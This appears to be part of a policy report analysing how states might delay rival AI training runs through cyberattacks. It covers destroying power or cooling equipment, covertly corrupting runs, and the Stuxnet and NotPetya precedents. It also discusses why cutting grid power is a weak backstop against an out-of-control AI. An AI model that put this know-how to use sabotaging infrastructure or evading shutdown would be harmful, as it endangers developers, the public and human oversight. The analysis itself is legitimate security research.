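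The discovery of an intruder could be enough to cause such doubts, even if the attacker had changed nothing. The doubts would matter most in an intelligence recursion, because a hidden flaw in one AI system could pass to its successors. Cautious developers would stop and investigate, but developers who felt they were losing a race might carry on with a model they didn't trust. The sabotage would then have made the project more dangerous without slowing it much. For a coercer that mainly fears its rival will lose control of a superintelligence, this would be worse than leaving the run alone.

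### Cutting the power and breaking the equipment

On December 23, 2015, hackers attacked Ukrainian power companies and left about 225,000 customers without electricity for up to six hours. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for a little over an hour. In both cases, operators restored power by working the switches by hand. An outage of that length would delay a training run by a few hours, plus the time needed to restart it.

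It might not even cause that loss, because data centers have backup power. On July 22, 2026, a high-voltage line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centers using about 3,800 megawatts promptly disconnected from the grid and switched to their own supplies. It was the largest such event that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had ever seen. PJM officials complained that the data centers were too sensitive and had disconnected over a fault that the grid's protective equipment had already dealt with. That sensitivity is a nuisance for the grid, but it also means that the sites quickly protect themselves from trouble on the grid.

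*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper from October, considers whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its electricity. It calls a grid cutoff "at best a weak backstop", partly because on-site backup power kept data centers running when two recent events cut them off from the grid. A foreign coercer would have the same problem and, unlike American authorities, could not send anyone to turn off the generators.

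Their paper deals with sites that run finished models, though, which are smaller and more numerous than the sites that train them. Backup power for a large training site costs far more, and its owner may buy less of it, since a run with good checkpoints can wait for the power to return. Generators also need fuel. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a fairly small Virginia site that had no grid supply to fall back on when its gas turbines went down for 24 hours in July. It got through the outage on diesel. It is much less clear whether a site a hundred times larger could do that for two weeks.

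To stop a run for months, an attacker would probably have to destroy something that takes months to replace, such as power or cooling equipment inside the site. Training already strains such equipment because all the chips start and stop work together, so their demand for power can jump or collapse within seconds. According to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), connected equipment can't easily absorb the repeated shocks. Shannon Miller, who runs the power company Mainspring Energy, compares a gigawatt data center to a city the size of Boston, half of which flickers on and off every few seconds.

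Equipment under that much strain may be easier to break, and its owner may blame wear for the damage. Only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip job came from cooling, so the failure logs are little evidence that a project could recover from losing its cooling. Engineers who replace broken chips every few hours may never have replaced a cooling plant, and may not have a spare. So the argument that centralized projects are fragile is stronger for this shared equipment than for the chips.

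### Three delays compared with a lead

The time that an attack costs is roughly a sum of three parts:

delay = work to repeat + time to investigate + time to repair or move

If a training run is planned to last 100 days, a crash that delays it by six hours in total barely changes the end date. If corruption begins on day 40 and the developers find it on day 50, they might stop for five days to investigate, then restart from the day-40 checkpoint. They would lose ten days of work and five days to the investigation, so the run would end on day 115. If an attack on day 50 wrecks cooling or power equipment that takes six months (180 days) to replace, the checkpoints survive, but the run ends on day 280 unless the developers can use them elsewhere.

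A second site greatly changes that last case. If the developers need three weeks to move and the other site has half as many chips, the remaining 50 days of work take 100 days, and the run ends on day 171.

The table compares each delay with a lead of three months and a lead of nine. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Result of the attack | Run ends on day | Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
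|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 100 | 6 hours | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Corruption found after 10 days | 115 | 15 days | 17% | 6% |
| Equipment destroyed, half-size second site | 171 | 71 days | 79% | 26% |
| Equipment destroyed, no second site | 280 | 180 days | 200% | 67% |

Only destroying equipment when the developer has no second site would erase even the three-month lead. Doing the same through corruption would take six successful attacks, each causing a 15-day delay, against developers who learned from every one. The coercer would probably also need new exploits. If the target is behind, these delays only put the coercer further ahead.

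The damage from corruption depends most on how long the developers take to notice it. If those in the example had found it only on day 100, they would have lost 60 days of work instead of 10. If it had also begun on day 10, they would have lost 90 days, nearly the whole run. That is the best case for a stealthy attacker, and it requires the developers' monitoring to fail for three months.

An attack can delay the whole project by less than it delays the main run, because researchers can make up some of the lost time by analyzing earlier results, preparing data, testing ideas on other chips and improving the design of the next model. But the loss could be larger than the table suggests if the rest of the company was waiting to use the model in its research.

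Even a delay that erased a lead would not stop the project. In tabletop exercises, where people play governments and companies in a crisis, Abecassis has commonly seen the American and Chinese sides secretly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both down but stops neither. As of April 2025, he had not seen a game in which cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results reflect what players think would happen. Still, a six-month delay could be valuable to a coercer with a use for the time, such as negotiating an agreement or preparing its own defenses.

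### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet is the most relevant precedent because so much depends on destroying equipment. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought that Stuxnet could well have broken them. They weren't certain, because bad manufacturing might also have been to blame and they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers that Stuxnet targeted. Abecassis, who puts Stuxnet's likely reach at a similar 11%, expects that an attack on AI chips would also fall well short of reaching them all. The chips may differ from one another and belong to different organizations, and an operator who notices the damage spreading can turn off the power.

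Iran recovered fairly soon. The United States Institute of Peace's summary, *U.N. reports new information on Iran’s nuclear program*, puts the number of centrifuges enriching uranium in early 2011 at 5,184, about 18 months after the total had dropped by 1,000. Enriched uranium production may never have fallen. Albright and colleagues found that it rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, roughly when the centrifuges were breaking, although it stayed far below the machines' designed output.

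Analysts drew very different conclusions from much the same inspection reports. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet's effect "significant" in an update quoted in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Jones, in *What Cyber Attack?* (2011), stressed that Iran's production had held steady. Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), judged the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought the attack might even have benefited Tehran overall. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That growth rules out a lasting halt but not a slowdown, because nobody knows how much Iran would have produced without Stuxnet.

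Like a large training cluster, Natanz had parts that failed routinely. Up to 10% of its centrifuges might fail in a normal year, so Iran had designed the plant so that they could be replaced quickly. The frequent failures helped hide the sabotage, and the design helped Iran repair the damage. If an attack halfway through a 100-day training run destroyed 11% of the chips, and the developers could rearrange the job to use the rest, the remaining 50 days of work would take about 56 days. An attacker would do far more damage by breaking something that all the chips shared.

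The NotPetya attack of June 2017 did much more damage than Stuxnet, much of it outside Ukraine, its target. Western governments blamed the Russian military for the malicious software, which made computers unusable by scrambling their data. It spread around the world within hours, reaching the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others. American officials estimated the total cost at about $10 billion. Maersk had to reinstall some 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took about ten days.

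Hackers can disable a very large organization all at once, but at Maersk the disruption lasted days rather than months. The larger problem for a coercing state is controlling who else the attack hits. An AI developer may share its cloud provider, software and suppliers with hospitals and banks, some of them in the coercer's own country. Making an attack strong enough to be sure of stopping a training run would increase the risk of hitting those hospitals and banks too.

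### Why leaders might discount the threat

Stuxnet's effect was still in dispute years later, and a leader who has only heard a threat must guess at the effect beforehand. In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, Martin Libicki (2018) argues that this uncertainty makes cyberattacks a weak deterrent, because people easily dismiss uncertain harm. With an air raid, both sides have a fair idea of what the bombs will do and what it will cost to rebuild. Before a cyberattack, the victim doesn't know what the attacker can do, the attacker only partly knows the victim's defenses, and neither may know how long the victim will take to recover. Libicki considers recovery time especially important because the pain of a cyberattack is, to a first approximation, proportional to it.

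An example shows how much room this leaves for wishful thinking. Suppose that an attack on a training run has a 60% chance of achieving nothing, a 30% chance of costing 15 days and a 10% chance of costing 180. The average delay is

0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.10 × 180 = 22.5 days

and 18 of those 22.5 days come from the one outcome in ten. A worried leader will dwell on the lost half year. A confident one can say, correctly, that there is a 90% chance of losing 15 days or less. If the coercer could instead guarantee a delay of 22.5 days, the average would be the same but the confident leader would have nothing to wave away. Libicki draws the same conclusion about threats in general: of two with equal expected harm, the more predictable one should deter more.

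Libicki acknowledges that uncertainty could just as well frighten people into exaggerating the danger. He thinks this is less likely among the leaders who most need deterring, since anyone tempted to provoke the United States has to be optimistic about the outcome. But such leaders may also fear what will happen if they do nothing. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 both had this fear and thought war was worth the risk. A government that rushed to build superintelligence because it feared falling behind might reason similarly.

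The coercer is also unsure what an attack would do. If it can't tell whether the attack would set its rival back an afternoon or cause another NotPetya, it may decide against attacking because the effect could be too weak or too strong. A target that expects this will take the threat less seriously, whatever the coercer says in public.

Libicki was writing about cyberattacks as punishment, whereas sabotage of a training run is mostly denial. This difference helps the coercer a little, because the coercer only has to make the project fail, not work out how much pain would change a leader's mind. But recovery time is still a problem, and the target knows more about it than the coercer does. The target's engineers recover from crashes every day and can tell their government how long it takes. They can say much less about recovering from an attack that destroys the cooling plant, so a threat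 of that kind has the best chance of worrying them.

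## Proving a capability without losing it

To threaten a data center's cooling plant, a coercer has to make the target believe that it can reach the plant's controls. Showing the target the exploit would be the best proof, but once the target fixes the flaw, the coercer can no longer carry out its threat. If the coercer keeps the exploit secret, the target has only the coercer's word that it exists. Anyone who threatens a training run with a cyberattack faces this dilemma.

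*Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) gives the example of a threat to attack the floodgates of a particular dam. The dam's owner can then remove the threat by strengthening the control system or disconnecting it from the internet.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for weapons and methods that may stop working once an adversary learns about them. A state can hide such a capability, but then it deters nobody, like the secret doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. It can announce the capability and risk disbelief. Or it can demonstrate the capability and give the adversary a chance to develop a defense. Hackers lack the easy solution the Soviets had in the film, where the machine would have worked just as well after an announcement.

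### Flaws, footholds and techniques

A coercer that reveals too much can lose the use of a flaw, a foothold or a technique. A foothold is access it already has inside a particular network, such as hidden software or a stolen password. Footholds are the easiest to lose, because an operator who knows where to look may be able to remove one in an afternoon. The coercer may be able to regain access if it has another flaw or password to use.

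The flaw itself is a mistake in a product, and it usually lasts a little longer. The maker has to write a patch and each customer has to install it, so a flaw that no longer works on the target may remain usable elsewhere for months. A technique is the know-how, such as Stuxnet's way of hiding the damage from the plant's operators. Publicity helps defenders watch for a technique but doesn't make it useless. Hackers caused Ukraine's second blackout a year after the first, when the industry already knew such an attack was possible.

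So only flaws and footholds come close to being single-use, and only against a target that reacts quickly. A frontier AI company would probably react quickly, since its engineers watch the cluster around the clock. But Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that most attacks don't use zero-days, which are flaws the product's maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker who gets in by tricking employees has less to fear from publicity, because software updates don't stop people from making mistakes.

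Showing one attack can also spoil others that use the same flaw to get in. Neuman and Poznansky hope that tailor-made tools will limit this, and quote former CIA director Michael Hayden, who said that attackers often have to build a tool by hand for a specific target. Showing one such tool need not expose the others, but they could still all rely on the same flaw.

### How long secret flaws used to last

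A coercer that keeps its exploits secret still loses some of them when somebody else finds the flaw or the software's maker rewrites the code for other reasons. The best-known figures on how fast this happened before AI come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND. It covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to a private research group, which Ablon treats as a stand-in for a government's hackers.

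The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before the public learned of them. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group held. The group could also replace its losses quickly, since it developed more than 70% of its exploits in a month or less.

If a stockpile lost flaws at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 1.2% of them each month. A government could stockpile exploits at that rate without much worry, but Ablon advised attackers to keep a few flaws for each software package and to rely on any one of them only in short-term plans. She also warned that the results apply only to similar collections. She could compare one private stock with public knowledge, but not with what other governments secretly held.

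*Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, gives a higher cost for the same kind of stockpile. It estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years. The simulated program developed 20 exploits and other components a year. Even 100 of these weren't enough if each lasted only until the next minor software update.

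In Tierney and colleagues' data on 233 real flaws, the median working life ranged from 58 days for web development software to 1,169 days for home routers and similar equipment. Most of these lives are much shorter than the ones Ablon found, partly because Tierney and colleagues started the clock at the last major update before somebody discovered the flaw and counted only flaws that makers had already fixed. Both studies cover flaws that their holders were trying to keep secret, so neither measures how long a flaw lasts after a coercer shows it to a target.

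### Burning one exploit to advertise the rest

Neuman and Poznansky propose that a coercer sacrifice one exploit. It privately sends the target's leaders its demand and the details of a flaw they didn't know about, but it doesn't attack. The target can fix the flaw, but it can also use it to judge what other exploits the coercer might have. Because the coercer loses the exploit, the disclosure suggests that it is serious, and giving up a valuable exploit suggests that it cares a lot. Because the message is private and harms nobody, the target's leaders can give in without public humiliation.

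Suppose a coercer sends such a message to a government whose leading AI company is two months into a training run. If the message reveals a flaw in the company's email system, the leaders learn little about the danger to the cooling plant. They learn a great deal if it reveals a way into the cooling controls, but the coercer has then given up one of the few exploits that could have caused a long delay. The company will search the rest of its systems, and it may disconnect the controls from every outside network. (Neuman and Poznansky themselves think states are unlikely to have many of the most damaging exploits.)

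The target may also doubt that the coercer has any exploits left. Neuman and Poznansky think the target can be reasonably sure that the remaining exploits are at least as damaging as the one it saw. That seems too strong. If a coercer's only good exploit is about to stop working anyway, perhaps because the company is replacing the equipment, the coercer loses almost nothing by demonstrating it.

Even if the target gives in, it may not do so for long. On a podcast from the journal International Security (2021), Austin Long said that he and Brendan Green expect little from revealing secret capabilities in a crisis, because the adversary can back down, fix everything it has just learned about, and reopen the dispute two years later. This is especially easy with a training run. The developers can save a checkpoint, stop as the coercer demands, fix the vulnerabilities and resume, perhaps within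 weeks. To gain more than a brief pause, the coercer would need a concession that the target can't quickly reverse, such as dismantling part of the data center.

### How many ways in are enough

Since this approach depends on a stock, it helps to work out how large the stock must be. In an invented example, a coercer has five independent ways into a target's systems, and each month there is a 10% chance that the target closes any given one. A particular way in still works after a year with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%. The chance that at least one of the five still works is

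1 − (1 − 0.9¹²)⁵ ≈ 0.81

If the monthly chance of losing each way in is 30% instead of 10%, the same formula gives a coercer that starts with five ways in only a 7% chance of having at least one left. It would need to start with about 120 to get back to 81%. At 1.2% a month, the rate implied by Ablon's average, it would almost certainly have at least one of the five left.

The calculation assumes that the target closes each way in independently of the others, which it often wouldn't. Five flaws in the same product may all disappear when the target switches to a competing product, and five footholds may disappear when it rebuilds its network. Adding a 5% chance each month of a general cleanup that closes everything brings the 81% down to 44%. If the five always closed together, the coercer would be no better off than with one, at 28%. Burning an exploit makes a cleanup much more likely, so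 a coercer that burns one to prove it has a stock puts the rest at risk.

The coercer may not know which of its ways into the target's systems still work. Checking them risks discovery, and the target might leave a vulnerability open to see who uses it. In *Article Review 145*, which discusses Green and Long's research, Holmes (2020) notes that the owner of a completely secret weapon never gets realistic practice with it, and the weapon may fail when used. A coercer can buy the same cooling controller as the target and experiment on it, but it probably can't build a copy of the whole plant.

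A real coercer would also keep looking for new ways in. If it finds them at a steady rate, its stock settles at an average of

stock = new ways in per month ÷ share closed per month

If a target closes 10% of a coercer's access routes each month, the coercer must find one new route every two months to keep five. At 30%, it must find three every two months, which a large team of hackers might manage. A coercer can therefore cope with a target that makes repairs quickly. But when repairs are that fast, an exploit it sacrificed in the spring to prove its capability is weak evidence of what it can do in the autumn, so it may have to sacrifice another.

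### Reputation, credit and demonstrations elsewhere

A coercer can rely on its reputation without giving up an exploit. Nobody who has heard of Stuxnet will assume that American hackers can't damage industrial equipment, and that reputation doesn't reveal a vulnerability the target could fix. But it also doesn't show that the hackers can currently get into a particular data center.

A coercer could keep its reputation current by revealing exploits that have stopped working, but it would have to prove that it had them while they still worked. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic solved a similar problem for a different purpose in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026). They published cryptographic fingerprints of documents about flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work backward from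 the code to the document, but once the researchers release the document, anyone can check that it matches.

A coercer could privately send its target such fingerprints and release each document once the flaw it described became public. The target would learn that the coercer regularly had working exploits months before anyone else knew of the flaws. The target would still have to guess which exploits the coercer has now, but it would learn something about how the coercer's hackers work. There is no public sign that any government does this.

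A coercer could also attack first and claim credit afterward. The attack may well expose the flaw anyway, so a claim reveals less than a demonstration beforehand would, and it lets the target know that an unexplained failure was a deliberate warning. But other states or criminals could claim the same attack, so the coercer has to give details that prove it was responsible, and those details help the target's investigators. For instance, if the coercer had quietly corrupted a model, the developers might learn from its claim roughly when the tampering began. They could then restart from an earlier checkpoint without spending weeks working out which ones were safe.

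Demonstrating on another target keeps the coercer out of the data center it wants to threaten. If it attacks a real company elsewhere, though, that company will investigate, and the resulting fix may reach the target too. The coercer could avoid this by testing on its own equipment and sending the target's leaders a film of a cooling plant like theirs wrecking itself, without showing how the attack works. Green and Long describe a similar case from the 1980s, when the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it misleading information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. But leaders who receive the film might still believe that their own plant is better protected.

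Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that what a state can safely reveal depends on whether it has other ways to do the same job and whether the adversary could easily respond. After the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published intercepted Soviet air defense conversations. It had other ways to listen, and Green and Long think it could expect the Soviets to be slow to change their communications.

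The United States at first hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, then later discussed it openly. In the 1960s it kept the ability secret because it had no substitute and expected the Soviets to counter it fairly easily. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets built missiles with a longer range and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of the ability and discussed it publicly, even in testimony to Congress. American officials had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew why they needed them.

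A software flaw in a training cluster resembles the submarine secret of the 1960s. The cluster's dependence on power and cooling equipment is closer to the situation in the 1980s, because the target may know all about the weakness and still need months to get spares. A coercer can therefore openly describe the damage that losing a cooling plant would cause, but it can't safely reveal how it would get into the plant.

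### Sabotage that the target blames on itself

All of these methods try to convince the target that the coercer can hurt it. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, built a formal model in which sabotage helps the coercer because the target doesn't know about it. The coercer makes its demand openly and backs it with a threat of economic sanctions. Meanwhile it secretly makes the target's project look less promising than it is, so that giving up the project seems a smaller sacrifice. The game goes as follows:

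1. Chance determines whether the coercer is skilled or unskilled at cyberattacks. An attack costs a skilled coercer less. The target doesn't know which kind it faces, and believes with probability p that the coercer is unskilled.
2. The coercer decides whether to threaten sanctions, which the target sees, and whether to attack, which the target doesn't see.
3. The target receives a signal, θ, of its project's chance of success. Without an attack, θ equals the true chance, b. With an attack, θ = b / (1 + γ), where a larger γ means a stronger distortion.
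4. The target either gives up and gets nothing, or continues. If it continues, it wins a prize worth V with probability b, and it pays S if the coercer threatened sanctions.

The attack in the model breaks nothing and works only by changing what the target believes. Vićić and colleagues concentrate on the case in which both kinds of coercer threaten sanctions but only the skilled kind finds an attack worth its cost. A target that sees a low signal then can't tell whether its project is weak or the signal is false. It estimates its chance of success as

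pθ + (1 − p)(1 + γ)θ

and gives up if that estimate, multiplied by V, is less than S.

Some invented numbers illustrate the benefit of secrecy. Suppose sanctions cost 30% of the prize's value and an attack halves the signal (γ = 1). If sabotage were impossible, the target would quit whenever its chance of success was below 30%. The table shows how the possibility of sabotage changes that.

| Target's belief that the coercer is skilled | Sabotaged target quits if its true chance is below | Unsabotaged target quits if its true chance is below |
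|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |

When the target thinks a skilled coercer is unlikely, sabotage can make it abandon a project that had an even chance of success. As the target grows more suspicious, this effect shrinks toward the 30% that sanctions alone would have achieved, though the coercer still has to pay for the attacks. The coercer can't just stop attacking, because a suspicious target that sees a true signal assumes the truth is better than the signal suggests. In the bottom row, it quits only below 16%.

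An unskilled state with a fearsome reputation is always in that position, so exaggerating one's hacking ability is a mistake in this model. Vićić and colleagues conclude that states have a reason to keep such abilities secret, which may offset the reason to advertise them for deterrence. A coercer would have trouble following both this advice and Neuman and Poznansky's.

The formula somewhat overstates how effective sabotage is. Attacks produce low signals, so a low signal is evidence of an attack, but the target in the model doesn't become more suspicious when it sees one. If every true chance of success were equally likely at the start, a target that accounted for this would quit below 36% in the middle row, not 40%. Sabotage would still help the coercer, but less than the formula implies.

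Vićić and colleagues apply the model to Iran, whose leaders fired nuclear scientists over the failures that Stuxnet caused and became more willing to negotiate in the same years. They admit that nobody can know whether Iran would have negotiated without Stuxnet. What happened after its exposure fits the model more clearly. Iran accused Israel immediately after a fire at Natanz in 2020, and Iranian politicians suspected sabotage when the plant lost power in 2021. In North Korea, Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage after a series of missile failures, and he publicly celebrated his missile scientists instead of blaming them. (Experts disagree about whether the United States seriously tried to sabotage those missiles.)

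For an AI project, the open pressure might be restrictions on chip exports, and the hidden sabotage might cause repeated training runs to produce poor results. The target's developers could conclude that their methods had stopped working, and its government could decide that the money would be better spent elsewhere. But strategists have been writing about sabotage of AI projects since 2025, so a target today probably belongs near the bottom of the table. Sabotaging its cluster also wouldn't stop its developers from seeing competitors succeed with similar methods. Under this model, there is also a tension within MAIM, whose proponents want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another, including the covert steps. A state that does so makes its hidden sabotage less likely to convince the target that its methods have failed.

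### AI as a source of exploits and of repairs

During 2026, AI began to change how fast attackers can find new ways into a system and how fast targets can close them. Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. In one test, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Claude model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning.

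A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The cost is a tiny fraction of what Tierney and colleagues expected the Marines to spend, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an attacker who finds a flaw in an operating system still has to learn how a particular cooling plant works and turn the flaw into a weapon against it.

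Anthropic also gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing, and committed $100 million in usage credits to them and other participants. The program found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month with about 50 partners, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

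At first, defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, partly because human experts were checking the most serious reports before passing them on. Until a maintainer fixes a flaw, any attacker with a good enough model may find it too. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think the transition may be tumultuous.

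Defenders can also prove that software lacks certain kinds of flaws. This is a more permanent remedy than looking for flaws one at a time, because even a much better model can't later find a flaw of a kind that the proof rules out. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote mathematical proofs that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 test entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of one kind of chip and operating system. A training cluster runs far more software than that, and a proof about software doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

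Ablon's figures are therefore a poor guide to how long a secret flaw will last now, because the rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year comes from a period when people did most of the searching. If a coercer and the target's suppliers run similar models over the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Old flaws are especially at risk, though a 27-year-old flaw would once have been among the safest in a stockpile.

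If AI tripled the rates at which vulnerabilities are found and repaired, the coercer's average stock of exploits would stay the same, but it would have to replace them three times as fast. Burning an exploit would then be weaker evidence of resolve, because the coercer would lose so little by it, but stronger evidence that the coercer has more, because the target would know how easily a capable state can find them. On balance, this probably helps a coercer that wants to prove its ability, as long as it keeps finding new exploits and showing some of them.

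The companies that a coercer would want to threaten also build these models, and can use them on their own systems before anyone else. A state that fears falling behind in AI will often have a weaker model than the company it wants to stop. Whatever model it has, its best chance may be to target equipment that the company can't update quickly. In Tierney and colleagues' data, phones received minor updates every 20 days on average, while industrial control systems, the kind of equipment that runs power and cooling, received them every 178 days. An AI model may be able to write a fix in an hour, but someone still has to test it and install it on machinery that the training run depends on every day.

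## What cyber threats and attacks have achieved as coercion

Governments have hacked each other for more than two decades but have rarely changed each other's policies that way. In the main count of such operations, only 4% produced even a temporary concession, and all of those also involved other kinds of pressure. This is a poor record for anyone who hopes to stop an AI training run with a cyber threat. However, most of the operations had a purpose other than coercion, such as spying, and few of their targets resembled a frontier data center.

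### Why hacking makes a poor message

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) asked how well the theory of military threats applies to hacking. According to Passchier (2020), they worked out what the four requirements that Gomez also lists (communication, costs and benefits, credibility and reassurance) would mean in cyberspace. All four are hard to meet through hacking. Besides the familiar problems of quick repairs and of exploits that a coercer can't safely show, the victim may not know who attacked it or what the attacker wants it to stop doing.

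Gomez points out in his Elcano Royal Institute essay that spies and saboteurs use similar tools, so a state that has given in to coercion may find an intruder and assume that the coercion has started again. This is a particular problem for MAIM, under which each side keeps watching the other's projects. A government that canceled a training run would keep finding foreign hackers in its networks, and might conclude that it had canceled the run for nothing.

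Borghard and Lonergan also assessed six strategies that states use in war. They judged hacking likely to succeed at only three: attrition (wearing down the adversary's forces), denial, and decapitation (cutting leaders off from the forces they command). They were pessimistic about intimidation, punishment and risk (raising the pain step by step). Sabotaging a training run is mostly denial, one of the more promising strategies, but MAIM's escalation ladder also depends on risk, one of the less promising ones.

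They also hold that cyber coercion works only if the target knows who is behind it. Blagden (2020) disagrees in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, arguing that a coercer has to reveal what it wants. He was explaining how a victim could retaliate against an anonymous attacker's interests, but the point also applies to the victim's decision to comply. If a country's largest training runs kept failing, its leaders could guess that some rival wanted the training to stop, but they still wouldn't know who could call off the attacks if they complied.

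States seldom try to meet these requirements. Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019), writing for RAND, found that states often use cyber operations to coerce their neighbors while denying responsibility, acting through proxies and making no clear demand. The researchers expect such attempts to continue, and perhaps to become more common, even though they are unlikely to succeed.

### Eleven concessions in 272 operations

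The 4% figure comes from *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019), which uses a dataset that Valeriano and Jensen maintain with Ryan Maness. The dataset covers publicly reported operations between states with an active rivalry, and leaves out criminals and other private hackers. One operation may include thousands of separate intrusions.

Valeriano and Jensen counted 272 cyber operations from 2000 to 2016: 148 were espionage, 89 were disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic), and 35 were degradation (damaging or destroying part of the target's networks or their functions). Only 11 operations appear to have produced a political concession, even counting temporary ones. Most of the 11 were long American campaigns against foreign spies, usually Chinese or Russian. For example, the United States covertly retaliated against Chinese hacking while pursuing a 2015 agreement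 to limit hacking for economic advantage.

All 11 combined hacking with something else, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats, so researchers can't tell from the count how much the hacking contributed. To find out, they would need to compare them with similar disputes in which a state used the same measures without hacking.

The 4% probably understates coercion's success rate because it counts espionage operations, and spies usually want to go unnoticed and demand nothing. If all 11 concessions came from the 124 operations that weren't espionage, the rate would be about 9%. If they all came from the 35 degradation operations, which are the closest to sabotaging a training run, it would be 31%. Both rates are upper limits, and both include the effect of other pressure.

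A larger version of the dataset has 433 incidents through 2020. *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, which Maness, Valeriano, Jensen and two colleagues wrote for the Modern War Institute to announce it, reports that the share of incidents with concessions fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. It lists 266 incidents in the earlier version rather than 272. Both percentages work out to about 12 concessions, so adding 167 incidents lowered the rate without raising the number of successes.

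### Hacking during wars

Wars allow a more direct test, because researchers can check whether one side fights less after the other side hacks it. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, ran this test on the fighting in eastern Ukraine. They collected records of 1,841 cyberattacks, mostly minor, and 26,289 violent events between 2013 and 2016, and kept only those that more than one source had reported. From these they counted each side's cyberattacks and violent events per day. Their statistical model predicted each of the four counts from the recent history of all four, while allowing for ceasefires, elections and holidays.

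If hacking had coerced either side, its violence should have dropped after a burst of cyberattacks by the other. Kostyuk and Zhukov found no reliable drop. They did find responses to fighting on the ground. When the rebels attacked more, government violence rose and peaked about two days later. Over 30 days, changes in government operations explained 12% of the variation in rebel violence, while cyberattacks never explained more than about 2% of the variation in either side's fighting. The two groups of hackers didn't respond noticeably to each other either. Data from Syria's civil war, with 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave similar results.

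The researchers also interviewed participants and experts, who offered several explanations. One was that Russia hadn't seriously tried, because it could already spy on Ukrainian networks and might have lost that access if it had attacked more aggressively. But the pro-Ukrainian volunteers were certainly trying, since their leader vowed to continue the daily attacks until the rebels laid down their arms.

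These findings are good evidence that blocking websites and hacking cameras doesn't stop soldiers who are already under fire. They are much weaker evidence about whether destroying a cooling plant would make a government give up an AI project, because few attacks in the data did physical damage. The study also measured responses over days, and a government would probably take longer to make that decision.

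Later wars have added little evidence that cyberattacks can coerce states. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly*, found that Russia's cyberattacks during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine fell far short of predictions. The Atlantic Council similarly found that cyber activities seemed to offer "an incremental edge" in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Khorrami (2025), in *Digital Frontlines*, judged Iran's cyber response largely ineffective operationally. Fear of escalation might explain Iran's restraint toward the United States, but the Modern War Institute points out that it can't explain the limited effects on Israel, because the two countries were already exchanging missiles.

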